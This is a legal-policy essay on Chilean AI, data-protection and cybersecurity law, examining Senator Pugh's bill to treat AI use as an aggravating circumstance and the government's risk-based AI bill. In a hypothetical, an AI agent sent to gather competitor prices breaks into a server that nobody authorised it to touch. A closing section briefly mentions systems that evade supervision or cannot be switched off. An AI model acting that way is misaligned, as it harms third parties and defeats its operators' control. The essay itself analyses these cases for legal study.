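Owners who sell their property have no further say in it, but under Law 21.719 people cannot transfer or waive their rights over their data, as Inostroza explains in *Datos personales datos de vida*. Someone who accepts payment for a medical history can still ask what the buyer is doing with it and object. In other cases, treating data as property would give people too much control. Chilean hospitals must keep clinical records for at least fifteen years, whatever the patient wants, and no one would call this taking the patient's property.

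Drago's account in Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026) seems better. He called data protection a civil and political right that protects people's liberties by preventing others from controlling them through their information. This is much closer to Pugh's worry about brain data, which was that people might lose the freedom to decide. A right to sell their data would do little to protect that freedom.

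### Ransomware at a hospital

Suppose criminals enter the network of a private hospital, copy its patient records and encrypt its appointment and laboratory systems. Staff discover the attack at six on a Monday morning. The hospital refuses to pay, and the criminals publish some of the records.

The attackers broke the cybercrime law by entering a system without authorisation, damaging data and obstructing the system's operation. Publishing the records is another crime, and the ransom demand may be one under the Penal Code. Anyone who knowingly buys or stores the stolen records also commits an offence. If the attackers used a server in another country that belongs to the Budapest Convention, Chilean prosecutors can ask that country to preserve the evidence. Prosecution may lead to a conviction in a few years, but it does not help the laboratory reopen.

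The cybersecurity law applies from the moment of discovery, because hospitals provide an essential service. The early alert is due by nine that morning. If ANCI has designated the hospital as an operator of vital importance, the update is due by six on Tuesday, while staff may still be moving patients elsewhere. ANCI may demand access to the network, but the hospital may require it to seek a judge's authorisation. The law would have helped most before the incident, if the hospital had kept backups separate from its network and practised working without computers.

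Patients mostly want to know whether their own records are among those published. Once Law 21.719 is in force, the hospital will have to report a breach like this to the data protection agency without undue delay and, because health records are sensitive data, tell the patients too. Until then, patients depend on the cybersecurity law, which lets ANCI order an institution to inform the people affected. They can also bring an action for protection, as Girardi did against Emotiv, if the hospital's conduct was illegal or arbitrary. *Data Protection in Chile*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper, confirms that this action covers the constitutional right to data protection.

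From October 2027, the hospital could face fines from one authority for reporting late and from another for protecting the records poorly. These are different failures, so two penalties are not necessarily unfair. But the rule that gives sector regulators priority over ANCI does not obviously cover a data agency that supervises every sector, and both authorities will want a report in the same week. A single window for reports would help the hospital most, but the law only directs ANCI to try to set one up.

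## Regulating AI: Pugh's bills and his reasons

In June 2023 Pugh proposed a bill that would punish offences more severely if they were committed using AI. Without this change, the hospital's attackers would face the same penalties whether or not they had used AI to write their malicious code. Pugh signed the bill first, followed by senators Luz Ebensperger, Ximena Órdenes, Ximena Rincón and Rodrigo Galilea. The single article of the bill, Bulletin 16.021-07, would add committing an offence "through the use or by means of artificial intelligence" to the aggravating circumstances in article 12 of the Penal Code.

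### The argument for the bill

In *Boletín N° 16.021-07*, Pugh, Ebensperger and colleagues wrote that digital technology was advancing so fast that some developed countries had tried to slow it down while they updated their laws. They also argued that no single regulatory design would suit all the uses of AI, which include recommending driving routes and films, helping to diagnose disease and searching astronomical data for supernovae. The senators concluded that comprehensive regulation was impossible for the time being and that legislators would probably have to deal with each area separately. Meanwhile, they argued, Congress should protect people's rights, starting with harsher punishment to deter misuse.

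The weakest part of the senators' argument is the claim that comprehensive regulation was impossible. As an example of regulating one area at a time, they cited the European Union, which they described as drawing up rules for ChatGPT. But as Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) point out in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, the EU's first draft dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and did not anticipate generative AI. It was an attempt at a general law, and the senators themselves mentioned that the EU wanted to be the first bloc with a comprehensive legal framework. In Chile, eight deputies had also proposed a general law on AI and robotics on 24 April 2023, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024). The senators could have argued that these were bad laws, but both proposals show that a general law could be written.

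The bill's deterrent effect is also doubtful. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and AI mostly affects that likelihood. A fraudster can now telephone from abroad in someone else's voice, and a longer sentence does not help the police find him. A better argument for the bill is that AI lets one offender deceive thousands of people, or people who would have seen through an ordinary lie, and that this deserves more punishment. That argument would support a narrower text than the one the senators proposed.

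### What it would do to a sentence

The Penal Code divides prison terms into degrees. The range of 541 days to three years, for example, is one degree. If an offence carries that range and there are no aggravating or mitigating circumstances, the judge can choose any length within it. With one aggravating circumstance, the judge must choose from the upper half, which starts at about two years and three months. If the range covers several degrees, one aggravating circumstance rules out the lowest. The judge may move up to the next degree only when there are two or more aggravating circumstances and no mitigating ones.

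A clean record is a mitigating circumstance, and mitigating circumstances offset aggravating ones. So for many first-time offenders, the use of AI would only cancel the benefit of a clean record.

Peru's Law 32314 of 2025 raises the prison sentence for computer crimes committed with AI by up to a third above the legal maximum (Osterling, *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial será agravante en la comisión de delitos*, 2025). Peru also wrote AI into specific offences (Sanguineti, *Criminalidad en tiempos de ChatGPT*, 2025). Pugh's bill would have a milder effect on each sentence but apply to far more crimes.

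### A cloned voice, a corrected letter and a disobedient agent

Suppose a man uses AI to copy a student's voice from online videos, calls the student's mother and persuades her to transfer money. The new aggravating circumstance would clearly apply, because AI made the deception possible. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the voice was synthetic and not a person's good imitation, which is difficult if nobody recorded the call.

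The bill offers nothing to the student, but a separate bill in the Chamber of Deputies would create a right to "digital integrity" that covers a person's image, body and voice. It would also place requirements on platforms and content creators. Deputies approved it in general with 128 votes in July 2026, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that heirs could act against an unauthorised AI recreation of someone who has died. The deputies' bill seems a better response to voice cloning because it doesn't depend on a conviction for fraud.

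Read literally, Pugh's text also covers someone who writes a threatening letter and has AI correct the spelling, even though the correction makes the threat no more frightening. A sensible judge might hold that the spelling checker was not a means of committing the offence, but the phrase "through the use" of AI is loose and offers little guidance.

Article 12 already contains two better approaches. It treats flood, fire and poison as aggravating when they can cause great destruction or hurt other people, so the danger of the method justifies the longer sentence. It also lists committing an offence at night, but lets the judge disregard this depending on the nature of the offence. Either approach would have spared the letter writer a longer sentence.

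The article doesn't define AI, which makes matters worse. The senators quoted two definitions only in their preamble, one from Chile's national AI policy and one from the OECD. *P. de la C. 1961* (Matos García, 2023), a Puerto Rican bill of December 2023, proposed almost the same aggravating circumstance and did define AI. A definition would help only a little here, because the OECD's includes systems that make recommendations, such as spelling checkers, and on the senators' own examples a burglar who follows a navigation app to the house is using AI. Most importantly, the article should require that AI made the offence substantially easier, more harmful or harder to detect. Defendants, as much as anyone, need the legal certainty that is central to Pugh's idea of digital trust.

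The hardest case involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out a competitor's prices, and it breaks into the competitor's server, which nobody at the company ordered or expected. Chilean criminal law mostly punishes intentional acts, and negligence only where a statute provides for it, and the agent can't stand trial. Probably nobody has committed a crime, so there is no sentence to increase. If a manager foresaw the break-in and accepted it, a court could find intent, and the aggravating circumstance would apply. Otherwise the bill has no effect. Of the three cases, only this one raises a new legal problem.

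Before Pugh and his colleagues turned to the Penal Code, nine deputies had introduced a bill on 15 May 2023 to amend it to punish the misuse of AI (Facultad de Medicina UC, *Modifica el Código Penal para sancionar el mal uso*, 2023). Neither bill has become central to the debate. Amunátegui and colleagues did not mention either one in their December 2025 survey of Chile's recent digital laws and pending bills related to AI. By then, most of the discussion concerned a much larger text.

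### The government's AI bill

President Boric sent an AI bill (bulletin 16.821-19) to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024, less than a year after the five senators called comprehensive regulation impossible. Like the EU's law, the bill sorts uses of AI by risk and imposes heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. Corte Suprema de Chile's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024) sets out the duties and fines in the bill's original text.

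| Risk level | What it covers | Main rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | For example, subliminal manipulation, general social scoring and indiscriminate collection of facial images | Ban, with some exceptions | 20,000 UTM (about $1.5 million) |
| High | Significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers | Risk management, records, human supervision and cybersecurity | 10,000 UTM (about $730,000) |
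| Limited | Minor risk of manipulation, deception or error in dealing with people | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM (about $365,000) |
| No evident risk | Other uses | General principles | None specific to this level |

The bans address Pugh's 2020 fears about mind control more directly than his own bill does. They cover subliminal techniques that manipulate people, and systems that assess people's emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. An employer who used AI with a headset like Emotiv's to monitor how staff were feeling would presumably break the ban on assessing emotions.

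The bill gives the state more freedom. It prohibits real-time biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, but exempts police and prosecutors when they use it to prevent or investigate crime (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial*, 2024). Anyone worried about a police state would find this exception very wide.

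Someone harmed by an AI system could also sue its operator, a term that includes its developer and any organisation that uses it. The company whose server the agent broke into could ask for compensation and for measures to prevent another break-in. But Chile's Supreme Court noted that these claims seem to assume the ordinary conditions for civil liability are met. The victim would still have to show that the operator was responsible, which may be hard when nobody chose what the agent did.

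Boric's bill assigned enforcement to the Personal Data Protection Agency, on the grounds that every AI system depends on data. This reasoning is weak, because many of the harms the bill covers have little to do with personal data, and the choice looks worse now that the agency is so far behind schedule.

### From Boric's text to Kast's

Congress merged Boric's bill with the deputies' motion of April 2023, bulletin 15.869-19. Pugh was not an author of either. The government credited the Senate's Future Challenges committee, which brought together more than 120 professionals in 2023 to discuss AI, but Pugh was no longer on its membership list that year.

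The government amended the bill five times in the Chamber of Deputies, and it reached the Senate with 18 permanent articles, down from 31 in the original. Carlos Amunátegui and his colleagues thought it still had a basic flaw. The same general-purpose model can write advertisements and assess job applicants, so legislators can't sensibly assign it a level of risk in advance. Amunátegui and his colleagues recommended rules for each sector, together with technical standards for how developers build models. He had earlier argued for neurorights, so his criticism did not come from a general hostility to regulating technology.

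Their proposal gives some support to Pugh's view that each area needs its own rules, but less to his bill, which applies one rule to everything in the Penal Code, including fraud, threats and burglary.

President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, wanted a bigger change. Lincolao, the science minister, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which emphasize investment and innovation (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). Experts warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, 2026).

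Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the finance ministry, the ministry that handles relations with Congress, and the President's advisers then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the replacement text. Officials responsible for public revenue were worried about a proposal that would have let technology firms immediately deduct the full cost of their investments from taxable income.

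After waiting for a government text that did not arrive, the Future Challenges committee voted unanimously in early November 2026 to approve the existing bill in general. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* gives 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments, including the government's. The bill was then ready for the general vote in the full Senate. Pugh could not vote on it there because he had left the Senate eight months earlier.

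### The dangers Pugh names

Pugh gave different reasons for regulating AI on different occasions. In his 2020 speech on neurorights, he warned of a state that reads minds and makes everyone think alike. The danger in the 2023 bill was crime, and the bill mentions disinformation only by citing a warning from Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, that instant propaganda would affect future election campaigns. His September 2026 column started from Chile's dependence on foreign technology, since the country will use frontier models that it does not build.

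The 2023 bill no longer mentions surveillance. The senators' one example of AI in Chilean policing is "Operación Influencer", in which AI helped the police arrest a gang of car thieves who had posted about their activities on social media. They presented this purely as a benefit. It may well have been one, but the kind of state Pugh feared in 2020 would also want software that searches people's posts for suspects, and he did not discuss how to limit it.

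Pugh's question about dependence is better than the answers so far. Boric's original text applied when people used an AI system's output in Chile, wherever its developer was. The current version, as CNN Chile describes it, covers developers, users, importers and distributors domiciled in Chile. A foreign laboratory with no Chilean office might therefore have no direct duties, and the burden would fall on the local firms that use its models. Pugh's preference for building on the cybersecurity law has the same limit, but it is realistic because Chile can inspect a bank or a hospital much more easily than a laboratory in California.

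None of this deals with loss of human control, the possibility that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them and that people can't stop or correct them. The 2023 bill comes nearest when it mentions countries trying to slow the technology down and cites a Costa Rican bill written by ChatGPT as a sign that AI could sustain itself. But the senators treated the Costa Rican case as a curiosity, and they assumed in their remedy that the offender would be human. Pugh made the same assumption in 2021 when he said that there are no ethical algorithms, only ethical programmers. His remark is a useful reply to companies that blame their software, but it doesn't fit the agent that broke into a server, because neither its programmer nor its user intended the break-in.

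The government's AI bill does more here. It would require high-risk systems to be designed so that trained people can supervise them, and operators would have to deactivate, withdraw or recover a system that broke the rules. These duties would catch many ordinary failures but would be much less useful against a system that hid what it was doing or that its operator could no longer switch off. Amunátegui and colleagues also report criticism that the European model does not resolve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

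### Broad law in 2020, one rule in 2023

Pugh has used the speed of technology to argue both for and against broad rules. In 2020 he wanted them in place before the technology arrived, because the law is usually too slow. In 2023 he and his colleagues thought AI was moving too fast for a general law, so they wanted Congress to begin with one limited measure.

They can be reconciled. A legislator can reasonably want a constitutional principle, such as the neurorights amendment, to be broad and a criminal rule, such as the 2023 bill, to be specific. By June 2023 millions of people were also using ChatGPT, so it was too late to legislate in advance. Pugh put people's rights first on both occasions.

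Still, the two positions are hard to reconcile. If a broad principle could protect brain activity from devices that hardly existed, Congress could have adopted one for AI that included human supervision and a right to compensation, and added details later. An aggravating circumstance is almost the opposite of early action, because it has no effect until someone has committed a crime. It isn't specific either, since it covers every offence and every kind of AI.

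The stalled neuroprotection bill might have given Pugh a good reason to change his mind, because a senator who had watched it stall could fairly have decided that a small measure was worth more than another ambitious proposal. He and his co-authors instead argued that a general law was impossible. Within a year the government had sent one to Congress, though its troubles since then suggest they were right to expect difficulty.
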